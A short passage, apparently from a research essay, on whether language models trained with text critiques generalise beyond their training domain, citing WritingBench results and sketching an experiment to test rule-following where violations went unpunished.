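A rule is most useful if the model also follows it in situations where training never punished a violation. The text-feedback experiments provide only indirect evidence on this, because the critiques were about writing well, not obeying a prohibition. The model that scored 6.71 on WritingBench had trained only on stories, while the test included other kinds of writing. It beat the better GRPO version by 0.42 points, compared with 1.97 on stories, so what it learned from critiques carried over to some extent.

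A direct test would give the model a rule that covers many situations, punish violations in only some of those situations during training, and count violations in the others. It would also need a comparison model trained with the same punishments but without the rule. Otherwise the experimenters could not tell whether the model had followed the rule or generalised from the punishments, as the playroom agents generalised from the objects they had practised with.
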